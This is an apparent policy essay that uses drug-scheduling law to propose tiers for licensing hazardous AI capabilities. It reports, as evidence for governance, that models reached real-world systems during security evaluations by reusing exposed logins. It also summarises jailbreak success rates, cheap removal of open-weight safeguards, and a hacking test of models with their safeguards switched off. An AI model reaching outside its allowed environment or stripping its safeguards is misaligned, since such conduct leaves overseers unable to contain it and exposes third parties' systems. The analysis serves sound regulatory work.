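This rule began in 1968 as a response to careless prescribing. The Brain Committee, a government inquiry into drug addiction, had reported in 1965 that a handful of doctors were the main source of heroin for Britain's growing number of addicts. One of them had prescribed almost 600,000 tablets in 1962. Ministers chose to restrict which doctors could prescribe heroin to addicts, rather than stop all doctors from prescribing it, as the United States had. A law on AI could similarly leave a model in general use and license particular people for its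 most hazardous use.

### Permits in Australia and the United States

An Australian team needs approval from both federal and state authorities. A human research ethics committee reviews the project. The trial's sponsor then either notifies the federal medicines regulator, the TGA, or asks it to evaluate the trial first. The state or territory health department authorises the team to hold and use the Schedule 9 drug, and the form of this permission varies by state. The authorised prescriber scheme, which covers treatment outside a trial, is separate.

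If the drug comes from abroad, the team also needs a licence from the federal Office of Drug Control. The Office generally licenses organisations rather than individuals, and expects them to have suitable security and storage. It may also require a permit for each shipment.

In the United States, a scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug must register with the DEA and submit a protocol that describes the purpose of the research, the amount of the drug, where the work will happen and the security there. HHS assesses the researcher's competence and the merit of the protocol. A researcher who wants more of the drug, or wants to do something outside the protocol, has to go back to the DEA. A doctor already registered to prescribe Schedule II drugs can generally do research with them under the same registration.

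The permits differ in what the authorities license:

| Permit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| British domestic licence for Schedule 1 | An organisation at one site, for one year |
| British licence to administer a Schedule 1 drug | A team giving the drug in an approved trial |
| British import licence | One shipment |
| British licence to treat addiction with heroin, cocaine or dipipanone | An individual doctor |
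| Australian ethics approval | A project |
| Australian state or territory permit | Varies |
| Australian import licence | Usually an organisation |
| US registration for Schedule I research | A researcher working to a protocol at a registered place |

The Home Office decides British domestic licences mainly on whether the site is secure. It also asks why the applicant wants the drug, but leaves the scientific and ethical merits of a trial to other bodies. The American system makes scientific review part of drug licensing. That could stop a badly designed study from getting the drug, but a change of plan can also require a new official decision.

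### The evidence that licensing holds up research

Scientists have long complained about these rules. In a 2013 article, *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation*, David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued that controls on cannabis, MDMA and psychedelics had made research on them difficult and in many cases almost impossible. Nutt had chaired the ACMD until the Home Secretary dismissed him in 2009. All three were researchers with long experience of the drugs, but they did not measure how many studies the law had prevented.

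A fall in the number of LSD studies is hard to attribute to drug controls alone, because the research already faced other obstacles before the 1971 Convention. American law had required stronger evidence from drug trials since 1962, and Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s.

The ACMD's December 2023 report contains the fullest British evidence. A minister had asked for advice on barriers to research with all Schedule 1 drugs, and the ACMD consulted universities, companies and others. Academics said that a domestic licence took about a year to obtain, while many research grants lasted three years. A team whose grant had already started could therefore spend a third of the grant period waiting for a licence.

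The year's wait and the fee of more than £3,000 were especially hard to fit into pilot studies, the short, cheap projects researchers use to win money for larger ones. One academic could not apply for the licence until a grant was in place to pay for it, though in that case a drug company was funding the work and could cover the fee. Another team paid £600 for a lockable fridge-freezer on top of its licence fee.

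The report has serious limits as a measure of delay. The ACMD's published table accounts for only 17 responses. Of these, 16 named time as a barrier, 15 regulation and 14 money. Only 12 came from organisations that had applied for a controlled drugs licence. People who had struggled with the system had more reason to respond, and many respondents would benefit from looser rules. Home Office records of application times would have been a better test, but the ACMD did not publish them.

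Other estimates of the wait vary, partly because they measure different things:

- The Home Office's figure of up to 16 weeks covers only the time between a complete application and the call to arrange a visit.
- Obtaining a licence can take at least six months even when the applicant has everything ready, according to the CQC's *Controlled drugs*, a guide from England's health and care regulator.
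- Campaigners quoted in Business of Cannabis' *Much needed or more delays* put the wait for a Schedule 1 licence at up to 14 months, against two to three months in Canada and the Netherlands.

A year is therefore a plausible estimate for the whole process, especially for a first-time team. One respondent told the ACMD that studies had taken about 12 months to start, even with institutional support and experience of earlier licences. Nobody appears to have published an average.

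Evidence on the cause of the delay is somewhat better, because universities can compare Schedule 1 with Schedule 2. The same respondent said that buying and storing the drugs was similar under both schedules, but that licensing and paperwork were much heavier under Schedule 1. The ACMD concluded that the extra time and cost of the domestic licence were the most significant barriers for academics. Companies reported similar barriers for drugs in every schedule, as expected, since they always need a licence.

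The rules probably also affect what scientists study. One company told the ACMD that only well-funded, top-priority work could bear the cost of a Schedule 1 licence, and that useful questions without much commercial potential had to wait. That is the company's opinion, but it is consistent with the fee, which is the same for a small university study as for a large commercial trial and is negligible only for the trial.

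Chemists at the start of drug development may screen thousands or even millions of compounds to find one that acts on a particular target in the body. Some of these compounds may fall under a generic control although nobody has yet studied what they do. Products containing less than 1 milligram of a controlled drug are exempt if the drug is in a form that nobody could recover or use, but regulators designed this exemption for diagnostic test kits, and companies were unsure when it applied to research. The ACMD had earlier suggested a limit of 100 milligrams for research on synthetic cannabinoids, but a single limit is awkward because a harmless amount of one drug can be many doses of another.

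British researchers do still study Schedule 1 drugs. In August 2026 King's College London's *Promising results from first UK trial of psilocybin for depression* reported the country's first publicly funded randomised trial of psilocybin, in which a single dose improved depression significantly more than a placebo. The trial shows that a determined university team can get through the licensing system, but not how many other teams gave up or chose another drug.

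Delay could do more damage in AI research than in drug research, because an AI model may be out of date after a year's wait, while psilocybin will still be the same compound. A team testing the dangers of a new model would need its licence within weeks for the findings to be of much use.

### Whether the licence prevents diversion

The Home Office says it licenses controlled drugs to prevent their misuse and their diversion from lawful holders to unlawful ones. It is not clear how much the Schedule 1 licence contributes to this in universities and hospitals. The ACMD did not think diversion would increase if the government dropped the licence for these institutions, provided they followed the Schedule 2 rules.

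The ACMD gave no figures on thefts to support this view. It said that Germany and some other countries exempt certain scientific work, and that it knew of no reports of increased diversion or misuse there. This is weak evidence, because the lack of reports may only mean that nobody checked for diversion or misuse.

A better reason to agree with the ACMD is that British universities and hospitals already hold heroin, cocaine and ketamine for research without a domestic licence. All three have large illegal markets, so if exempt laboratories were poor at looking after drugs, the problem should have appeared with these drugs first. A psilocybin trial also uses very little of the drug. Giving 100 patients one dose each of 25 milligrams, a common amount in trials, would take 2.5 grams. Anyone who wanted psilocybin for other reasons could more easily pick the mushrooms that contain it, which grow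 wild in Britain.

The licence lets officials check people and premises before any drug arrives, and they may find security problems that the institution has overlooked. If few drugs have gone missing from licensed laboratories, these checks may be the reason. Heroin prescribing in the 1960s shows that lawful holders can become a major source of illegal supply, although the doctors involved were treating addicts, not doing research.

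The Home Office has a form on which organisations report thefts and unexplained losses of controlled drugs. It could probably get some idea of what the licence achieves by comparing losses from licensed and exempt laboratories, adjusted for the amounts they held. Without such a comparison, the evidence that the licence delays university research is stronger than the evidence that it prevents diversion from universities, though neither is very good.

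This does not support exempting universities from an AI licence. The ACMD's advice relied on the Schedule 2 rules staying in force. Universities have decades of practice in locking up drugs and recording their use, and inspectors know what to look for, but universities have no comparable routine for unguarded AI models.

### The British plan to exempt universities

The ACMD's most important recommendation in 2023 was that universities and hospitals should be able to do research with Schedule 1 drugs under the rules for Schedule 2. It also recommended that organisations of any kind, including companies, should not need the domestic licence for a clinical trial that the MHRA and the Health Research Authority had approved. Storage and record-keeping rules would stay the same.

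Neither change would let doctors prescribe psilocybin outside a trial. The ACMD's plan would keep these drugs in Schedule 1 and alter the rules for certain researchers. According to the University of Manchester, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee had gone further in August 2023 by urging the government to move psychedelic drugs to Schedule 2. The ACMD saw some drawbacks in moving drugs individually. It would have to advise on each one, and there might not be enough research to justify a move, which is the circularity problem again.

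The government took until 16 July 2025 to reply. Ministers agreed in principle to exempt universities and hospitals, but only if this proved practical, and they wanted to pilot the exemption first. It would cover possessing, supplying and administering Schedule 1 drugs, but a university would still need a licence to make, import or export them.

Ministers offered less for approved clinical trials than the ACMD had asked for. They would first remove the separate licence to administer the drug, then measure the effect before considering further changes. The government accepted that this licence duplicated checks by the MHRA and ethics committees, which already supervise trials. A company would still need its licence to possess and supply the drug.

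Ministers did not accept a recommendation to exempt some of the organisations that supply universities with drugs, saying its wording confused supply with production. If they never grant that exemption, universities may save time on their own licences but still depend on a few licensed suppliers.

The government also declined, for the time being, to exempt "approved research organisations" as a class. The ACMD had suggested this in 2021 for research on synthetic cannabinoids, and Philp (2023), then the policing minister, asked the ACMD for other options. Both the government and the ACMD thought it hard to define a research organisation without creating loopholes. An established university is easy to recognise, but a small company that calls itself a research organisation might have a genuine research programme or might be using the label as cover. Anyone drafting an AI law that gave special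 access to "researchers" would have the same problem.

Progress since July 2025 has been slow. A cross-government working group first met that September (Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*, 2025) and met again on 23 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*, 2026). On 27 April, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the group was still developing the policy. She said the government remained committed to the changes and would publish plans "in due course", but gave no date for the pilot (Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*, 2026).

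The pilot could produce the evidence that the ACMD lacked. The council wanted the Home Office to evaluate the changes formally three years after they took effect, and the government accepted the need for an evaluation. If officials record waiting times, the number of new studies and any losses of drugs, they can compare the exempt institutions' records from before and after the exemption.

### The HALT Fentanyl Act

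President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the emergency listing of fentanyl-related substances permanent, on the same day that the British government replied to the ACMD. Congress also used the Act to make research on Schedule I drugs easier.

The US Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) creates a faster route for some studies. A study qualifies if the FDA has allowed the drug's investigational use in people, or if the health, defence or veterans' department is running or funding the work. A scientist who is already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug can send the Attorney General a notice and begin 30 days later. If the scientist has no such registration, the Attorney General has 45 days to grant one or start proceedings to refuse it. Laboratory work funded only by private or university money does not qualify unless it is part of an approved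 investigation.

Other parts of the Act reduce the number of registrations an institution needs. BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that employees of one institution can work under a single researcher's registration, and that one registration can cover several related sites in some circumstances. Registered researchers can also do certain small-scale manufacturing without a separate licence. These changes reduce repeated paperwork, but someone must still register.

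The Act also lets scientists continue their work when a drug they are studying enters Schedule I. The DEA (2026) added the synthetic cannabinoid CUMYL-PEGACLONE to the schedule in May 2026 and gave registered researchers the same 90-day window as in its tryptamine proposal. According to PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*, if the DEA moved to refuse an application, the researcher would have to stop work or request a hearing, which the agency would have to hold within 45 days.

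The faster route has worked less well. Congress gave the Attorney General until 16 January 2026 to issue rules on how the research provisions would operate. Six months after that deadline, the rules had not appeared, according to *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) by Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP). SSDP campaigns against strict drug laws. It had opposed the Act's permanent listing of fentanyl-related substances but had worked to get the research provisions included. Some of its members hold Schedule II registrations and had notified the Attorney General that they intended to use the new route. They said they had received no help in using it.

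## Which AI capabilities would meet the test

British drug law lists particular substances, so an inspector knows what to look for in a laboratory's safe. An AI law would need to list something equally definite. It could list whole models, versions of models without safeguards, capabilities, or training data.

### What the law would list

A list of named models would be simple to write but would soon have gaps, because developers keep releasing new models and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. A safety evaluation covers only the version tested, as Toh and Jain point out, so a model that passed can have altered copies that would fail.

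A law could instead cover every model whose training used more than a set amount of computing, much as a generic control covers a family of compounds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can apply such a threshold before training starts. However, computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Toh and Jain would therefore rely mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities.

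A list of capabilities would resemble Britain's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, which defines substances by their effect. It would cover any model with a listed capability, whoever made it. But nobody can lock up a capability or record it in a register, as they can with a drug. An unguarded model is easier to treat as a controlled item because it is a file or service that particular people can access.

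Training data exists before the model does and somebody holds it, so controlling it could work where a dangerous ability depends on a small body of unusual data, as may be true of some work on viruses. Data controls would do little about hacking, since models can learn to find software flaws from ordinary code, which is all over the internet.

Drug law distinguishes the substance it controls from the reason for controlling it, such as the risk of misuse. An AI law could likewise assess capabilities and control the unguarded models that have them. It would still have to deal with guarded versions of those models, which have the same capabilities.

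### When safeguards make a capability unrecoverable

According to the ACMD, a product needs no domestic, import or export licence under Britain's "exempt product" rule if it contains less than 1 milligram of a controlled drug and nobody can recover the drug. An AI model with safeguards might warrant a similar exemption if its users could not recover the hazardous capability.

Open-weight models would fail this test at present. In the Llama 2 experiment, removing the model's safeguards cost less than $200. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed safeguards with about 100 training examples, and others who weakened a model's safety training with harmless examples. A customer who adapts an open-weight model for ordinary work could therefore damage its safeguards by accident.

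Hosted models are harder to judge. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports the company's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

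Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for users it considers risky. One forbidden answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with every step of an attack. A regulator would have to test the whole system, including how quickly the company notices a determined user and cuts off the account.

The 1 milligram limit has no obvious equivalent for AI, but AI capabilities differ in how much harm one failure can do, just as drugs differ in potency. If a model reveals a software flaw to the wrong person, the software's owner may be able to repair it in time, but nobody can fix a flaw in the human immune system with an update. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a much higher failure rate for safeguards on hacking than for safeguards on virus design.

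Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe two biological models whose developers left out data on viruses. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which works with genomes, did poorly at predicting which changes help human viruses to survive and spread. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, which improved its predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving out data therefore gives less protection if outsiders can get the data and train the model further.

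This matters more for biological models. A chatbot can learn to refuse a suspicious request, but models trained on biological data cannot, because they cannot recognise a user's intent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who can use it. A downloadable biological model with a listed capability is therefore very unlikely to qualify as an exempt product.

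An exemption for a model with safeguards should cover only one tested version and one method of release, and should end if someone shows how to recover the hazardous capability. A new jailbreak can suddenly defeat a safeguard, while the trace of a drug in a test kit stays as hard to extract as it was when officials exempted it.

### Danger and accepted use in five cases

Danger and accepted use, the considerations that separate heroin from LSD in British law, give different answers for five AI capabilities.

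| Capability | Possible harm | Accepted use | Closest drug schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Serious, but owners can often repair the flaws | Daily work for software makers and security teams | Schedule 2 |
| Attacking networks unaided | Serious, and possible at low cost | Authorised tests of an organisation's defences | Schedule 2, with a special licence |
| Designing more transmissible viruses | A pandemic | A small amount of approved research | Schedule 1 |
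| Practical help with chemical weapons | Mass casualties | Research on protection and treatment | Schedule 1 |
| Automating AI research | Uncertain, but could hasten other hazards | Work at AI companies and universities | Neither |

### Finding software flaws

Models have become much better at this work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

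Defenders use the same ability. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, offers free AI scanning to operators of railways, hospitals and other critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

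A research-only licence would stop much of the work of finding and fixing software flaws, because repairing a hospital's software is maintenance, not research. The ability to find flaws should therefore be classed with Schedule 2 drugs.

One possible objection is that AI helps attackers more than defenders because attackers can use it more freely. An NCSC official made this argument in September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. At that time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

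The details of those attacks weaken the case for a research-only tier. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. They combined widely available attack software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Restricting the best flaw-finding models would probably not have prevented these attacks, and it could have made the weaknesses slower to fix.

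### Attacking networks unaided

To take over a company's network, an intruder must get in, move between systems, gain higher privileges and deal with whatever goes wrong on the way. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since completed an attack on a much harder network.

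The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy did not deliberately leave one. Each model started without login details for the network, on a computer that could reach it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the section used for research.

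| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did original security research along the way, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for hacking ability.

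Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions of the test, several of which made the models' task easier:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
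- The systems lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

The test therefore measured what a model without safeguards could do against a well-built but unmonitored network. It did not measure what a member of the public could do with the safeguarded version, or how well a model would do against an alert security team. The results may also be an underestimate. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

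Even with those limits, the test shows a serious hazard at a price almost any criminal could pay. But attacking networks has an accepted use. Organisations hire specialists to break into their systems and report what they find, and some of the software used in the recent criminal attacks began as a tool for them.

Britain requires a special licence to treat addiction with heroin, and an AI law could control cyberattacks by AI models in a similar way. Security teams could use models to find flaws in their own code, but would need a special licence to let models carry out attacks without human help. The owner of the target network would also have to authorise the attacks.

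The licence would need stricter conditions than a drug licence, because a model can cause harm while its lawful holder is using it as intended. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, without the help of a thief or dishonest employee. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Besides the secure storage that drug inspectors check, AI inspectors would have to check that a model under test could not reach outside systems.

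### Viruses and chemical weapons

Designing a virus that spreads more easily between people is the clearest candidate for a research-only tier. The harm could be global, and few people have any reason to do it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already made bioweapons meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years. The experts worried most about biology that could cause a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks.

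Opinion surveys are weak evidence of what models can do. A randomised trial tested whether language models released by mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, though there were signs that the models helped with some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. It is old by the standards of AI and provides little evidence about experts using specialised models.

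Scientists have some legitimate reasons to make viruses more dangerous in a laboratory, such as learning which natural strains could start a pandemic. Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons, and two of these involved such research. The company said it was difficult to determine the users' intentions. The licence should therefore require approval of both the institution and the project, because a legitimate researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question.

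Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, have drawn a line through biology that is close to the one between Schedules 1 and 2. They divide biological questions into three sets:

- The most dangerous questions, such as how to assess the pandemic potential of an engineered organism. Models should refuse to answer these for general users, and developers should leave the material out of training data. Biosecurity specialists could get access after extra vetting, to check what a model can still do.
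- Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering. Verified scientists could get answers from models with controlled access.
- Ordinary biology, including general facts about risky subjects. Models should always answer.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions for the three sets: 249 for the most dangerous, 149 for the middle set and 144 for ordinary biology. Each question went through three rounds of review. The exercise suggests that experts can classify particular questions fairly precisely, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a legal list. However, Marshall and colleagues kept only questions on which the reviewers agreed, so the test may contain fewer borderline cases than a regulator would face.

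They also warn that a malicious user could put together an answer from several models if companies draw the line in different places. A legal list would at least give companies under the same law a common line.

Vaccine developers would need some protection from an overly broad listing. They benefit from models that predict how a virus may evolve to escape immunity, but similar knowledge could help someone design such a virus. Prediction for vaccine work could go in a Schedule 2 tier, while the deliberate design of more transmissible viruses stayed in Schedule 1. However, many models might be able to do both.

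For chemical weapons, governments have already mostly settled which uses are acceptable. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets countries make the chemicals on its strictest list only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in limited amounts. Putting practical AI help with these weapons in a research-only tier would extend the same policy from the chemicals to the instructions.

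The listing would have to be narrow, because doctors need to know how to treat poisoning and factory workers need to know which chemicals are unsafe to mix. Neither group needs help producing or delivering a weapon. A few defence laboratories may need a model without safeguards to study protective equipment or test whether other models' safeguards work.

### Automating AI research

Drug scheduling fits automated AI research least well. The worry is that AI systems could make AI research much faster, producing hazardous capabilities before anyone is ready for them. But the work consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, which companies and universities do every day.

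A research-only tier would permit automated AI research, the activity that creates the danger. Schedule 1 controls are based on the assumption that a drug is reasonably safe in an approved laboratory and becomes a problem if it gets out. Automated AI research could cause problems inside the approved laboratory, even if nobody outside ever obtains the model.

Schedule 2 would also be unsuitable, since the developer is both the main professional user and the main source of risk. It would be better to control the activity itself, for example by limiting how much a system may do without human approval. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale of autonomy that could help set those limits. It ranges from systems that only respond to direct prompts to systems that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how they are deployed. They also argue for a ceiling on capability, above which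 nobody should build or run a system under any form of access.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal for a tiered list in this field applies to data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which depend on what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from the data. A version of the scheme appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
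|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other levels |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive or avoid detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms |

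Most biological data would be in level 0, with no restrictions, and the controls would become stricter at each higher level. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure computing environments, which health researchers already use for patient records. Scientists send their code into these environments, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. If a scientist trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights have to stay inside too.

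This scheme is closer to drug control than most AI proposals are, because there is a definite thing to protect, a place to keep it and a record of who used it. It would restrict new data before it became generally available and would not try to recall data that is already public.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume, perhaps wrongly, that the most dangerous abilities require data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, so their criteria put much of that data in the higher levels. They acknowledge that several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread. If models can learn enough from sequences, the lower levels would need tighter controls or the whole classification would need revision.

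Strict controls could also do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the early days of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This exception is sensible, but someone would have to invoke it quickly, because scientists may need the data before governments agree on how serious the outbreak is.

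The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has proposed a companion scheme that sorts biological AI tools by risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary, with one governing what goes into a model and the other governing who may use it. Its author, an academic, doubts that university laboratories will readily adopt managed access to their tools, because promotion committees reward scientists for publishing open code and weights. A legal requirement could overcome that reluctance, though universities would still have to pay to host and maintain the tools.

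### Whether general models can be separated by use

If the law listed capabilities rather than individual models, it would not need a new entry each time a company released a model, and it would treat two equally dangerous models alike. It could also cover a small biological model trained with too little computing to cross a general threshold.

The main objection is that a general model's capabilities cannot be separated from one another. GPT-6.2 Astra uses the same weights to take over a network as it does to write harmless software. If having a listed capability puts a model in the restricted tier, millions of people could lose a useful product because of a capability that almost none of them wanted to use.

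Under Toh and Jain's three-tier scheme, any one characteristic can put a system in the top tier, so a developer cannot lower the tier by saying that the product is for education. Good safeguards only ease the conditions of access within the tier. A highly capable general model would therefore be open only to vetted organisations, however good its safeguards. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the most capable systems would concentrate power.

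A better approach would be to follow British cannabis law, which schedules different products separately. If a model's capabilities brought it under an AI law, the law could similarly put the version without safeguards in the research-only tier and leave the version with them on sale for general use.

This answer depends on the safeguards working. It therefore suits hosted general models, where the company can watch for misuse and repair a failed safeguard, but it suits open-weight models poorly, for the reasons already given. Specialised biological models may not need it, since a law could restrict a model built for virus design without affecting general chatbots. Some experts cited by Bettelheim and Owens favour systems made for specific research purposes over agents that plan and act on their own. These purpose-built systems would also be easier to classify.

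### How a listing should end

Unlike a drug listing, an AI listing could be out of date within a year. In April 2026 a model completed an attack on a weakly defended network for the first time, and by mid-November two models had beaten a hardened network. A list that used the April result as its threshold could soon cover many ordinary models and fail to single out the most dangerous.

A listing would lapse on a set date unless officials published fresh evidence that the capability was still hazardous and that the restriction still reduced the danger. The law would have to require this evidence for every renewal. An expiry date alone does little to prevent needless renewals, as Congress showed when it repeatedly extended the emergency fentanyl order.

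A fixed expiry date suits hacking better than virus design. Once criminals can get a hacking capability from an open model, keeping it from defenders is likely to do more harm than good, so its spread is a reason to end the listing. Drug law has no such principle, and cannabis stayed in Schedule 1 for years while large numbers of people used it. Hacking differs because a hospital's security team may need the same model as an attacker to defend against it, whereas widespread cannabis use did not mean hospitals needed cannabis to protect themselves.

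Virus design remains dangerous even when more people can do it. Vaccines take far longer to produce and distribute than software updates, so defenders gain less from having the same tool as the attacker. If a listing lapsed because officials missed a deadline, the damage could be permanent. For viruses and chemical weapons, it is safer to review listings periodically and keep them in force until someone decides to remove them. Both biological frameworks call for regular reassessment as knowledge of the risks improves.

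Reviews would need to be frequent. Britain's temporary drug orders last up to 12 months, which is longer than the interval between the two network tests. A review every six months would be more realistic for hacking, with a power to act sooner if a model showed an unexpected jump in ability. Biological listings could probably be reviewed less often, provided that officials could suspend them during an outbreak.

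Many models could leave the tier sooner by being released with safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra followed a similar path, though no legal tier existed. AISI tested a pre-release version with its hacking safeguards off from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model later that month. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to show that users could not readily recover the listed capability from the public version. If the safeguards failed, the authority could reverse its decision about a hosted model but could not recall downloaded weights, so it should require much stronger evidence before allowing an open-weight release.

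## How AI companies vet users of restricted models

AI companies already decide which outsiders may use their models with fewer safeguards. The idea goes back at least to 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Miles Brundage and 25 other researchers, discussed "central access licensing", in which customers would use an AI system through a central service, on the provider's terms, without getting a copy of it.

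In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, developed a broader version called "structured access". The developer would control how each user interacts with a system and withhold information that could help users get around the limits.

At first the companies vetted few people. In a 2025 report, Anthropic said it let some users past the filters on its models after checking by hand whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and protected its information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to selected institutions that already had contracts with the company. These institutions could get more detailed answers on biology with some potential for misuse, but the models still blocked help with weapons. Both companies built much larger programmes in 2026, starting with access to hacking capabilities.

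### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was much more capable than the company's previous best model. Instead, Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own defences.

Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 organizations that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access.

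Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure would hurt many people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. When the Home Office licenses a laboratory to hold psilocybin, it considers whether the laboratory will look after the drug, but not how much the country depends on the laboratory. Choosing partners by importance made sense while Anthropic could supply only a few, but it left out small organisations however careful they were.

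### The Cyber Verification Program

Smaller organisations can apply to a second scheme, which used to offer a single level of access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the scheme into three tiers and added the more capable Mythos models. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
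| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, and building the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

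All three tiers include the same models: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic relaxes a different number of the safeguards against hacking in each tier.

Anthropic also sells the public a version of its best model, Claude Mythos 5.2, under the name Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. In this way, Anthropic does by contract roughly what British law does with cannabis products.

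An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes the work, and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and states that it has certain security measures.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its competence, for example through professional certificates. It also needs proof of a wider security programme. A testing firm can rely on a single recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. If it has none, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent example of its work.

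Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. For current models, Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review.

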